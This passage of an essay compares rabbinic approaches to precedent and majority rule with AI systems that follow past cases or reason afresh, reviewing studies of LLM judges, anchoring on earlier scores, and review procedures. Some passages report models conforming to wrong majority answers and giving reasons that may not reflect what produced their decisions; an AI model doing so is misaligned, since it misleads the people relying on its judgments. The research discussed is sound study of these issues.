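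Communities may have an easier task than judges. The Jews of Toledo agreed to follow Maimonides except where Asher disagreed with him. Asher's son Judah objected that this contradicted his father, who had forbidden judges to pick an authority without proof. Abraham reports the answer given in *Kovetz Shiurim*, that people may be able to tell which scholar is greater even when they cannot decide the law, and that a community may adopt a scholar as though it were appointing a court.

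Patients choose surgeons in a similar way, by reputation and results. A judge's results are harder to see, but a community could ask whether scholars with no obligation to him have accepted his past departures from the codes. If those scholars keep finding the same kind of gap in his proofs, he is probably not competent to depart from the codes, however certain he feels. If they repeatedly come to agree with him, the community has some reason to trust him on the next question, even before anyone has checked his answer.

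### Whether many books are many judgments

Jewish law does sometimes decide by majority. The rabbis give two examples in the tractate Hullin, as Sefaria translates it. If nine of ten shops sell kosher meat, a piece of meat found on the street in front of them is kosher, and if the Sanhedrin is divided, its majority decides.

Shimon Shkop, a Lithuanian Talmudist of the early twentieth century, thought these examples counted against Sefer ha-Chinnukh. The ten shops are a known group that can be counted without a theory about shops in general. The claim that most judges are usually right is a generalisation about courts everywhere, like the claim that most women can bear children, and the rabbis looked for a separate source for such generalisations. Abraham replies that people learn about childbirth by observing a sample of women, but they cannot collect old verdicts and check which were correct,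 so confidence in a majority of judges rests on reasoning alone, as it does with the shops.

Yeshivat Har Etzion's *shiur 17 mechanics achieving pesak*, a class on how courts reach verdicts, discusses a different difficulty with majority rule. The Tosafists asked how two judges against one can make a defendant pay, since a court may not take money from a person just because the facts usually favour the other side. For example, even if most people who buy an ox want it for ploughing, a buyer whose ox turns out to be useless for that cannot recover the price on that basis alone.

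The reasoning behind Sefer ha-Chinnukh's claim also has limits. Abraham finds that a majority helps when the judges are similar in quality and each is right more often than wrong. By simple arithmetic, if three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the litigants would do better with the expert alone. This supports the book's condition that the two sides be about equally wise.

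Karo's count of authorities had already drawn the objection that the Torah's majority rule covers only judges who sit together. A reader's question in Abraham's *Individual and Majority* describes two other positions. In the reader's view, Solomon ben Adret and Isserles recognised a separate rule of thumb for a judge who cannot decide from the proofs, while Shabbetai Kohen and the Egyptian authority David ibn Zimra thought the Torah's own rule also covered decisors who never met.

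Surprisingly, then, Shabbetai refused to follow most decisors in a dispute about Choshen Mishpat 66. In the explanation quoted in the reader, he found Maimonides' opinion compelling on his reading of the Talmud and did not think that the Tosafists and others had proved anything against it. He wrote that their rulings rested only on their proofs, and "once the matter is refuted, the building falls."

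His argument is partly about how to count opinions. If twenty scholars forbid something because of the same passage, a judge who shows that the passage means something else has answered all twenty. This would be harder if they had twenty separate proofs. But some of the twenty, like Rava, may have had an answer they did not write down. A judge in Shabbetai's position has a stronger case when he can show that the majority overlooked a source than when he weighs the same sources differently.

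A majority may also agree on a ruling for different reasons. Jewish Virtual Library notes that scholars disagreed about whether such a majority was binding. Suppose that three rabbis forbid a cheese, one because of the rennet, another because of the vat, and the third because of who made it. Their agreement is better evidence than if all three had repeated the same argument, since each seems to have looked into the matter himself. Yet each may reject the other two's reasons. If so, and they voted on each objection separately, every objection would lose two to one and the cheese would be permitted.

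### Judges who rule in sequence

A simple model shows how little agreement may prove when later judges have seen the earlier rulings. The figures are an original calculation, not taken from any rabbinic source. Judges decide the same yes-or-no question one after another. Each reaches a private finding, which is right 70% of the time and independent of the other judges' findings. He also sees the earlier rulings, but not the findings behind them. He weighs all this rationally and rules for the likelier answer, following his own finding if there is a tie.

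The first judge has only his own finding, so he rules by it. The second also rules by his own finding, because if it contradicts the first ruling, the evidence is tied and he breaks the tie in favor of what he found. Anyone who reads the first two rulings therefore knows what both judges found.

Suppose the first two judges both permitted the thing in question. The chance of two findings for permission is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if permission is right, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is wrong, so the odds in its favour are 49 to 9. If the third judge's own finding is against permission, he multiplies these odds by 3/7, which leaves 7 to 3. Permission is still more likely to be right, so he permits. He would also have permitted if his finding had been in favour, so the fourth judge learns nothing from his ruling. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, so he copies too, as does everyone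 after him.

If the first two judges disagree, their rulings cancel and the third rules as though he were the first. Each new pair has a 49% chance of agreeing on the right answer, a 9% chance of agreeing on the wrong one, and a 42% chance of disagreeing. The judges eventually settle on one answer, and the chance that it is wrong is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%.

| Who decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
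|---|---|
| One judge alone | 30% |
| Majority of five independent judges | 16.3% |
| Long line of judges who see the earlier rulings | 15.5% |
| Majority of eleven independent judges | 7.8% |

A judge who rules late in a sequence roughly halves his risk of error by deferring to earlier rulings, so ibn Migash's advice is good for him, but the group learns less. A sequence of any length is only slightly more accurate than five judges who work separately and then vote, and eleven such judges would be wrong about half as often as the sequence. Ten agreeing rulings may rest on only two independent findings. A reader who mistook them for ten independent findings would put the odds that they are right at nearly 4,800 to 1, when the actual odds are less than 6 to 1.

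Under the model, a judge should overrule the line if his own findings are right more than 49 times in 58, or about 84.5% of the time, however many copyists have joined it.

Economists call this kind of copying an informational cascade. The original models appeared in 1992, in Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

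The model's most important assumption fails for rabbis who write responsa, because they publish their reasons. If every judge in the line published his finding along with his ruling, the eleventh could weigh eleven findings and would err only 7.8% of the time. He could defer to the weight of the evidence and still add his own finding for those who came later. Published reasons also make a settled mistake easier to correct. Two judges who publish contrary findings bring the odds back to even, no matter how many judges have copied the earlier rulings, and even if the two follow the majority in their verdicts. The rebellious elder could contribute in a similar way by going home and teaching his opinion without letting anyone act on it.

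Other assumptions of the model fail in ways that make agreement weaker evidence. Rabbis read the same Talmud and often the same commentaries, so a corrupt text or a tempting misreading can mislead many of them at once. They can copy a proof without checking it, and readers of a code that omits the reasons know little more than the judges in the model do. Some people also keep quiet out of deference. According to a note in Sefaria's translation of the Shulchan Arukh, junior judges will not have the courage to contradict the senior judge if he speaks first.

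But rabbis did not simply rule one after another. Scholars in distant countries sometimes reached the same conclusion without having seen one another's work, and their agreement counts for more than it would in the model. Rabbis also differed in reliability, so one exceptional scholar's finding may deserve more weight than those of several ordinary ones.

A historian could estimate how many judgments the books contain for any ruling. In the dispute about wine, the historian would list the rabbis who forbade it and record which of them worked through the Talmudic discussion, which relied on an earlier rabbi, and which gave their own reason.

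## AI systems that follow earlier cases or reason afresh

A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, could do much of that historian's sorting. It could also answer the caller's question about the wine, either by finding and combining earlier rulings or by working through the Talmudic passage itself. Its developer has to choose between these methods or mix them, much as the rabbis did.

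### Can a machine give a ruling?

In June 2023, the podcast host Dovid Lichtenstein put the question to four rabbis, including Hershel Schachter. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Pasken?* ("pasken" is Yiddish for giving a ruling), Brand begins his summary of the episode with the reasons for scepticism. Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* concedes that current systems often give laughably wrong answers, and describes a hypothetical better one that has mastered all of rabbinic literature and reasons like a rabbi with perfect recall. Such a system could easily search the books of every earlier and later authority, a practice that Yosef Hayyim of Baghdad praised in a decisor.

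Raskin, a community rabbi in Petach Tikvah, argues in *AI Paskening Halacha* that perfect recall of the sources would not be enough. He says a decisor must also know the details of the question and how to apply the law to the situation, including whether the person is asking before or after the fact, how pressing the need is, and how observant he is.

Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate* includes an older rule that makes a similar distinction. A person gives a ruling in the strict sense only when he decides an actual case brought before him. If someone asks a student which authority the law follows, the student may say what he thinks, because he is not deciding a case. By this definition, a chatbot that lists opinions about wine poured by a non-religious Jew is acting like the student, but someone who asks it whether he may drink the glass on his table is asking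 for a ruling.

Abraham is more open to the idea. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, he wrote that AI could now replace the decisor, since it will answer a halakhic question with a ruling or a survey of opinions. A later column, *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, discusses the worry that a machine cannot understand the asker's situation from the inside. He considers this a deeper problem than finding sources, but points out that a human decisor whose life is very different from the asker's can go wrong in the same way. If empathy mainly consists of processing information about the asker's condition, a machine may be able to imitate it. He thinks AI can already produce religious talks but has more difficulty producing sound halakhic reasoning.

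In a 2025 exchange on Abraham's website, a questioner suggested that because God gave the law to human beings, human understanding must determine it, especially on matters nobody has discussed before. Abraham answered that the machine imitates human judgment and so rules as a human being would have. A reader called Shlomo then asked why he should set aside his own view for the machine's if autonomy has value and he is supposed to rule by his own judgment.

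Shlomo's objection resembles Judah Loew's complaint about codes. It applies to a rabbi who could decide the question himself, but much less to a caller who cannot, since the caller was going to rely on somebody else anyway. For the caller, the important question is whether the machine or the available rabbi is more likely to be right about his case.

Conservative rabbis have concentrated on responsibility. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins describes his responsum, which the movement's law committee approved in 2019. He concluded that machines may help people make momentous decisions, but that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025) returns to the subject now that people ask chatbots religious questions. It reprints a passage from the responsum in which Nevins argues that the commandments do not bind a machine and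 that it has no free will, so the person who put it to work remains liable.

None of these writers appears to quote the saying about the judge's eyes. In Sanhedrin, the rabbis used it to reassure a judge who feared punishment for an honest mistake, so it would be hard to apply to a machine. On Nevins's view, the person who relied on the machine needs that reassurance, and he can claim it only if he looked carefully at what was in front of him.

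### One request, two methods

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges in detail, though without reference to Jewish law. Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that jurisprudence, the study of how judges should decide cases, shares a structure with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In his comparison, training data plays the part of precedent, because a model finds statistical patterns in its training data and extends them to a new request, much as a judge finds patterns in earlier cases and extends them to a new one.

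Sometimes several answers fit the past equally well. A judge then considers things such as justice or policy, and developers train the model further so that it prefers some answers to others. Caputo compares using written principles with using cases to guide that preference.

One request in his paper, originally from an online legal-advice forum, is about writing a legal strategy for a mobile game company. Suppose the company's owner asks a chatbot to write it.

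The AI company Anthropic developed the method of written principles, which it calls Constitutional AI. Its researchers write a list of principles, the constitution. The model being trained produces pairs of answers to many requests, and a second model picks the answer in each pair that better satisfies the principles. The researchers then train the first model on these choices. For a request like the owner's, one answer might draft the whole strategy while the other outlines the issues and recommends a lawyer. The choice depends on how the second model interprets words like "helpful" and "harmless." Training shapes the first model's preference before the owner types his request, so the model can answer without consulting any earlier case.

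Researchers at the University of Washington developed the method of cases with funding from OpenAI. They drafted five types of response to the game-company request, from a warning that it broke the content policy to a specific answer with facts. Legal experts discussed which they preferred and what would change their minds, such as learning that many of the players were minors. The researchers used these discussions to list features that matter, including the user's location and the involvement of vulnerable people. A language model then wrote new versions of the request that varied these features, and members of the public judged an AI's answers to them. A model using this collection would compare the owner's request with the stored versions. If his players were mostly children, it would follow the answers people had preferred in the cases about children.

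Caputo expects the method of cases to be more predictable. Decided cases show a model what the people who chose them meant by "fair", which it would otherwise fill in from its training text. This expectation is reasonable, but the paper does not demonstrate the advantage. Caputo wrote most of it in 2024, before anyone had trained a model on such a collection, and he has since begun working with the Washington researchers.

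He also accepts that cases cannot replace principles, because something has to determine which similarities count. Rav Ashi had the same difficulty with injured animals. A reader of the cases must already have some idea of what the rules are for to see that, in the game-company case, the players' ages matter and the company's name does not.

In his first footnote, Caputo limits the paper to common-law countries, where precedent is "relatively binding on later courts." He excludes civil-law systems but mentions one of their doctrines, *jurisprudence constante*, under which a long series of similar decisions has a force that a single decision lacks. This doctrine resembles the consensus among decisors that Washofsky describes. The paper's scope also excludes persuasive precedent of the kind Asher ben Yehiel describes. A developer could apply Asher's approach by building a system that retrieves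 earlier cases and then either follows them or gives a reason for departing from them that others can check. Caputo's choice between principles and cases does not cover this design.

### Forum moderators and their precedents

In a related experiment, Chen and Zhang (2023) of the University of Washington compared binding cases with persuasive ones, although only for human decision-makers. Their paper, *Case Law Grounding*, started from the problem that people who apply the same written guidelines often disagree about borderline cases.

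In their procedure, a program first retrieves the fifteen past cases closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or as not applicable, much as a lawyer adopts or distinguishes a case. The outcomes of the chosen precedents determine the new decision. For comparison, other participants and the same model decided from written guidelines alone.

Chen and Zhang used two tasks. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments in three communities on Reddit, a discussion site. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale, and their answers had to match the ratings of either people who had often seen toxic content or people who had also been its targets. The participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 paid online workers. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The table gives the gain in accuracy,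 in percentage points, from using past cases instead of guidelines.

| Group whose decisions the answers had to match | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole forum (personal conflicts) | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

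After looking at the retrieved cases, the human participants also gave their own final decisions, which could depart from those cases. In four of the five groups, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from the guidelines. The gain appeared only when the cases a participant had marked as precedents determined the result. People seem to have been better at recognising similar cases than at using them to reach a decision, which is roughly what ibn Migash believed about the judges of his day.

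On the forum about personal conflicts, by contrast, the free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points, while binding precedent brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that the forum's moderators tolerated ambiguous posts, but say they lack the results to examine this properly.

The samples were small, and the human result for the coronavirus forum rests on a single batch of ten comments. The definition of "accuracy" is a more important limitation. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the forum's moderators had done or how the group had rated the post on average. If the moderators had been consistently unfair to newcomers, a system that followed their cases would have been unfair too and would have scored well. The experiment therefore supports following precedent where a community's own practice is the standard, as in Soloveitchik's tradition of practice. It offers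 much less support where the question is what a text means and the community may have misread it.

Chen and Zhang did not test persuasive precedent on the model, because the retrieved cases would not all fit into one prompt. Later models accept much longer prompts, so researchers could now run that test easily.

A more recent experiment, *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), separates the outcome of a past case from its facts. It uses invented requests for refunds, warranty repairs and claims under written policies. The requests studied were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent Chinese model. In all three models tested, new decisions shifted toward the recorded outcomes of similar past cases. In DeepSeek's model, the shift was tens of percentage points when the past cases were close variants of the request, and much smaller when they were variants of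 a different request under the same policy.

The researchers also tested the effect of the facts in two of the models, and in both the facts pushed the decision the other way. Contrast may explain this. If a past customer received a refund with an excellent excuse, the word "approved" favours the next customer, but his weaker excuse looks worse beside the earlier one.

The researchers warn that a system that retrieves past decisions can repeat errors in how they were recorded, and so deny valid requests or approve invalid ones. A model that changes its answer to match the recorded outcome may be repeating Mazli'ah's mistake with Maimonides' code.

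### A war-crimes appeal

The past cases in these experiments were examples of how people had applied a policy, but in a court a precedent can itself be the law. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested how a model handles such precedents by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decide an appeal in an international war-crimes case. The materials vary in whether they portray the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agrees with precedent, which makes four versions.

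Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, report that precedent strongly affected the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and that sympathy did not. The same was true of law students in the earlier research, whereas professional judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by a language model and edited by Posner and Saran, adds that they tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It still dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant.

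The summary attributes this tendency to the model's architecture, but failed prompts on one model cannot establish that. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that similar prompts somewhat reduced the formalism of the models they studied. They compared GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

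Katz and Zamir also report that providing precedents had little effect on the models, which seems to contradict Posner and Saran's result and the refund experiment. The difference may be due to the tasks. A precedent adds little when a clear rule and a firm instruction already settle the answer. It could matter much more when the precedent is itself the governing law, as in the war-crimes appeal, or when the case is close, as with the refunds. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving the same models all three kinds of case. The companies have since replaced all three of Katz and Zamir's models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

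Posner described a further test in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute, and they reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner was not reassured, because law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

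Asher required a judge who departs from precedent to have proofs, and a defendant's likeability is not a proof. The human judges in the war-crimes appeal therefore don't represent independent judgment in his sense, even if GPT-4o followed precedent. The experiment sets precedent against sympathy, so it cannot show how a model would treat a precedent based on a demonstrable misreading. To find out, a researcher could give models a statute, a decision that misquotes it, and a new case in which the misquoted words matter. One group of models would receive these materials without comment, and another would also be told to follow earlier decisions. The results would show whether the models notice the error and, if they do, whether they still follow the decision.

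### What each policy offers

Following earlier decisions makes an AI system more consistent and predictable. Suppose a shop's refund policy allows returns within thirty days "except in special circumstances," and a customer returns a coat on day thirty-two because she was in hospital. If the shop's system follows its past cases, she gets the same answer as the last customer who was in hospital, and a customer who knows those cases can predict it. Chen and Zhang add that when a decision-maker has to mark its precedents, an auditor can see exactly which cases it relied on and where two decision-makers diverged.

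Even Abraham, who favours independent rulings, recognises the strength of this argument. In *A Slave as a Master*, a lecture on rabbinical judges that does not discuss AI, he says that uncertainty about the law itself is a problem for legal systems because people need to plan contracts and commerce. He expects that if rabbinical courts had to run a whole legal system, some institution would settle the disputed rules to provide certainty.

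A system that follows earlier cases must also identify which ones are still valid. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests this ability by having a model read a US Supreme Court decision and name the earlier case it overruled. Readers of the Talmud likewise have to work out which of its opinions were rejected.

One argument for reasoning afresh is that following earlier cases repeats their errors. If the first clerk wrongly refused a customer who had been in hospital, a system that follows him refuses the next one too. If the system also stores its own decisions as precedents, the file soon holds hundreds of refusals that all rest on the clerk's mistake. Rabbis who copied earlier rulings took several generations to build up such a line of decisions, but a busy system could do it in an afternoon.

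New situations are another reason to reason afresh. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the coat on day forty because the dye causes burns. The nearest past cases concern customers who changed their minds or fell ill, and none of them helps much. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who said that people who make rules for the future suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim." The shop did not foresee the recall and had not decided what it would want to do about one. A system that can reason from the purpose of the returns policy will handle the coat better than one that looks for the closest match.

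Consistency is a weaker argument for precedent with models than with people. Katz and Zamir found far less variability in the models' decisions than in humans', so a shop that uses one model may get fairly uniform answers without showing it any past cases. Precedent still helps because customers can read published decisions, unlike a model's dispositions. It also helps when the shop replaces its model. The new one may immediately treat hospital stays differently unless the shop has kept the old cases and makes the new model consult them.

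### Where the comparison with a judge breaks down

All of this assumes that a model shown no precedents has a judgment of its own to use, which is true only in a limited sense. A model told to ignore the commentators and interpret the Talmud for itself has very probably trained on text that repeats what they wrote. Caputo remarks in a footnote that such systems can hardly avoid favouring majority opinion, since their answers reflect whatever view prevails in their training text. If he is right, a model that seems to reason afresh may be doing something like Karo's count, but without a list of authorities and with extra weight for whichever opinion people repeated most often.

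A rabbi's judgment also comes from his teachers and books, so he differs from a model only in degree. But he can usually say who taught him a reading, and he can go back and check it. Users of a model often cannot trace its reading to a source. Coan and Surden (2025) worry about the apparent neutrality of models' legal analysis, which reminds them of the old hope of removing human subjectivity from judging. A fluent answer could mislead readers much as Luria feared a printed code would.

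A researcher could measure how much a model's reading of a text depends on earlier readings. The test could start with a passage of the Palestinian Talmud. According to Sperber, a misreading of this passage produced the custom of avoiding wine before Tishah be-Av. The researcher could ask a model to explain the passage, and then an invented one with the same grammar and logic but a different subject. If the model reads the invented passage correctly but repeats the traditional mistake in the real one, it was reproducing the tradition.

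Competence is also harder to judge in a model than in a rabbi. A scholar who can decide loan cases by proof, as Asher required, can probably decide partnership cases that way too, because he learned both areas of law in much the same way. Models' abilities vary more between tasks. Flawless results in a choice-of-law exercise are weak evidence that a model can analyse a Talmudic dispute, and Abraham already sees a gap between their religious talks and their halakhic reasoning. Models would therefore have to pass tests in each kind of work before being allowed to depart from earlier rulings in it.

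Abraham's practical test would not help. In *A Slave as a Master*, he suggests that a scholar return to a passage after some time and see whether he still holds the same position. If he finds that he once wrote nonsense, he knows that he is not ready. The test works for people because they forget, learn and change their minds between readings. A model may give the same wrong answer a year later simply because its makers have not changed it.

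A judge must also give reasons that other people can assess. Posner doubts that models can do this reliably, since the reasons they give may not be what produced their decisions. The same is sometimes true of rabbis, as Washofsky warned about those who write responsa. This may not matter much for Asher's purposes, because his judge needs proofs that persuade other scholars, and they can check a proof against the Talmud however the judge reached it. But a shop or a court that wants to predict the next decision needs to know what produced the last one, and it cannot learn that from a good argument written afterwards.

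In Katz and Zamir's results, models followed the law or pursued justice depending on their instructions, which suggests another difference between a model and a rabbi. A rabbi chooses his own attitude to precedent, and other rabbis can hold him to it. With a model, whoever writes the instructions may make much of that choice, and a litigant may never see them. If a company tells its system to follow past refusals closely and past approvals loosely, the system's departures from past approvals reflect the company's preference rather than independent judgment.

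The largest difference is that one model can serve millions of people at once. When a rabbi in Frankfurt misread a passage, a rabbi in Baghdad might read it correctly, and a later scholar could compare the two. When one copy of a model misreads a passage, the other copies share whatever caused the error. The eleven independent judges in the earlier calculation reached a wrong majority answer only 7.8% of the time. If eleven copies of an equally accurate model always reach the same finding, their majority is wrong 30% of the time, the same as one copy alone. The error rate for a majority of models from different companies is probably somewhere in between, because they train on much of the same text.

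Once a model's developers have fixed a mistake, they can apply the fix to every copy, whereas a scholar who finds a misreading has to persuade the other rabbis one at a time. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and asking another copy of the same model is a poor way to look for it.

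## Whether a reviewer should see the earlier verdict

A second moderator, an appeals judge or another model can check for mistakes with or without seeing the first verdict. That verdict is useful evidence, since the first decider may have noticed something the reviewer will miss. But a reviewer who relies on it adds little, like the judges in the sequential model who copied earlier rulings. Several recent experiments measure how strongly an earlier verdict influences a reviewer.

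### Models that see an earlier score

Companies often use language models to grade text, and the grade from one round can end up in the prompt for the next. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier grade affects the new one. They had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some runs the model saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In others the prompt also called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

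The texts were the same with or without the earlier score, so a model judging independently should have given them the same marks. Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when shown the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average mark fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, while one small Llama model showed no clear change.

The researchers also used 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each case, and an older model had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it did not see the older model's label and 11.3% when it did. The older model had got the other 219 cases right. When the researchers attached a false earlier label to these, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

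A warning to ignore the earlier verdict prevented that fall, but it did not help when the researchers tried it on one of the scored texts. They recommend leaving the verdict out of the prompt where possible.

The earlier verdicts in these tests were random or wrong, so they had little chance to help. A company whose first decisions are usually right would also need to know what a reviewer gains from seeing a correct decision. The prompt with the earlier score also included an attempt number, so the score may not explain the whole effect.

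Other researchers study conformity to several answers at once by adapting Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people gave a plainly wrong answer about a third of the time after everyone else had given it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model answers after seeing seven participants agree on a wrong answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models tended to conform more when the vote was public. A public vote gives a model no extra information about the question, so treating the others' answers as evidence does not fully explain why these models conformed.

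Seeing an AI's findings had a large effect on one human reviewer in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated video advertisements. The reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings on screen, but in 19% of scenes from the same advertisements two weeks later, with the findings hidden. This comparison covers only one person. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, although only 46% of those findings matched the labels that people gave without seeing them.

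### When seeing the answer helped

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court may rule for the creditor after checking the papers. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case for this check. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such a judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

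Researchers built an AI assistant that says whether a case meets each legal requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They randomly divided 66 law students into two groups and gave each student 12 cases to review. Students who saw the assistant's recommendations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. They made 62% fewer errors in checking the balance when the original creditor wrote off the debt, which a reviewer has to find in the filings.

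The assistant working alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so students had good reason to listen to it. Those who used it caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students avoided. The students were new to this work, so court staff might benefit less. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the quoted evidence, because the students saw both.

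Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked online workers whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate. A second AI system had already researched the sentences, and the main comparison used the 280 on which its confidence was lowest and it was right about 60% of the time. The researchers divided the workers into ten groups of about 72 and showed each group a different part of the second system's work, or none of it.

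| What the workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence, but no verdict | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The small gain when the AI was wrong could be chance, but the evidence at least did no harm in those cases. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided workers when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and they were not significantly more accurate overall.

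In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. An experienced moderator may therefore need less help than a new one.

An earlier verdict seems most useful when the first decider is usually better than the reviewer and points to something the reviewer can quickly check. Even then, some people will not check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people reviewing an AI's fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less, though the relationship was weak.

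### Deciding separately

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared giving people an AI system's advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice.

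People were reluctant to give up their own answers. When the AI was right and a person had judged otherwise, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers chose it 71% of the time. This reluctance helped when the AI was wrong. People then kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Separate decisions did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

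The researchers calculated these results by combining decisions that people had already made alone, so nobody has shown that a working hospital would get the same gain. The procedure also brings in a second person for disputed cases, so some of the improvement may come from that extra opinion rather than from hiding the AI's answer.

### Rava's instruction as a review procedure

Rava told his students to consult him about any of his rulings they doubted and, after his death, neither to tear up such rulings nor to learn from them. The procedure below applies that instruction to reviewers, which neither Rava nor any later rabbi proposed. It also has the reviewer decide before seeing the earlier verdict, for the reasons the experiments suggest, whereas Rava's students had his ruling in front of them when they found their objection.

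Suppose a nurse posts a photograph of a child's scalded arm to warn parents about a kettle with a loose lid. A moderator removes it under a rule against graphic injuries, which has an exception for safety warnings, and the nurse complains.

The reviewer first gets the post, the rules and any evidence the moderator collected, but not his decision. She concludes that the exception applies and writes down why. She could guess that he had removed the post, since people seldom complain about posts that stay up. The platform can make guessing harder by also sending her posts that moderators allowed.

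She then reads the moderator's reasons. If he noted that a hospital wristband in the corner shows the child's name, she has missed something important. The removal stands, and she records the reason as the child's privacy, not the injury. The nurse can crop the picture and post it again. But if he wrote that the caption contains no warning when there is one in its second line, she can identify his mistake and restore the post.

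If the moderator wrote only "graphic," the reviewer asks him what he meant. He may remember the wristband. Rava promised to withdraw a ruling if he had no reason for it, but a moderator may defend his decision because he made it. The reviewer may be just as attached to hers. If they still disagree, a third person who has seen neither answer should decide. This tiebreaker comes from Berger and colleagues.

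Finally, suppose the moderator has left the company and nobody can recover his reasons. Following Rava, the reviewer leaves the removal in place, but no one uses it to decide the next photograph of a burn.

This last step fits the nurse's case badly. Rava's students could give a great scholar the benefit of the doubt, but a moderator who handles hundreds of posts a day may have pressed the wrong button. Overturning an old lawsuit also takes money from someone who has relied on the verdict, but restoring the photograph usually takes nothing from anyone. And because the removal does not guide later decisions, the nurse could post the same picture tomorrow and the reviewer would have to allow it. It would be sensible for a platform to keep this step for decisions about payments and drop it for posts. The platform should also make moderators record their reasons, so that reviewers seldom need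 this step.

The record matters even more if the first decider was a model, because a model questioned later may produce a new argument that played no part in its decision. But models have an advantage over people as reviewers, because the platform can run a model once without the old verdict and again with it, while a person can't forget a verdict they have seen. If the model changes its answer when it sees the verdict without any reasons, the platform has direct evidence that the verdict influenced it.

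### Whether Jewish courts hear appeals

Since the Talmud provides no regular court of appeal, rabbis have argued about whether Jewish law allows one. Bleich's *The Appeal Process in the Jewish Legal System* reports that opponents of appeals quote the Talmud's principle that "a court does not scrutinize another court." In the Talmud, this principle concerns the ceremony that frees a childless widow from marrying her late husband's brother. A court that later permits her to marry someone else may assume that the first court identified the parties properly. The principle saves the second court from rechecking everything, but does not clearly forbid that court to correct an error.

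Asher ben Yehiel cited the principle when he refused to reopen a case about an orphan that other judges had settled. He also allowed a judge to depart from a gaon's ruling. The two positions are consistent, because Rava too gave judges more freedom in deciding new cases than in overturning old rulings.

Bleich distinguishes a rehearing from an appeal. A litigant who only hopes that other judges will agree with him is not entitled to a second trial, but one who identifies a specific error may raise it in another court. Bleich bases this partly on Rava's condition that his students see an objection.

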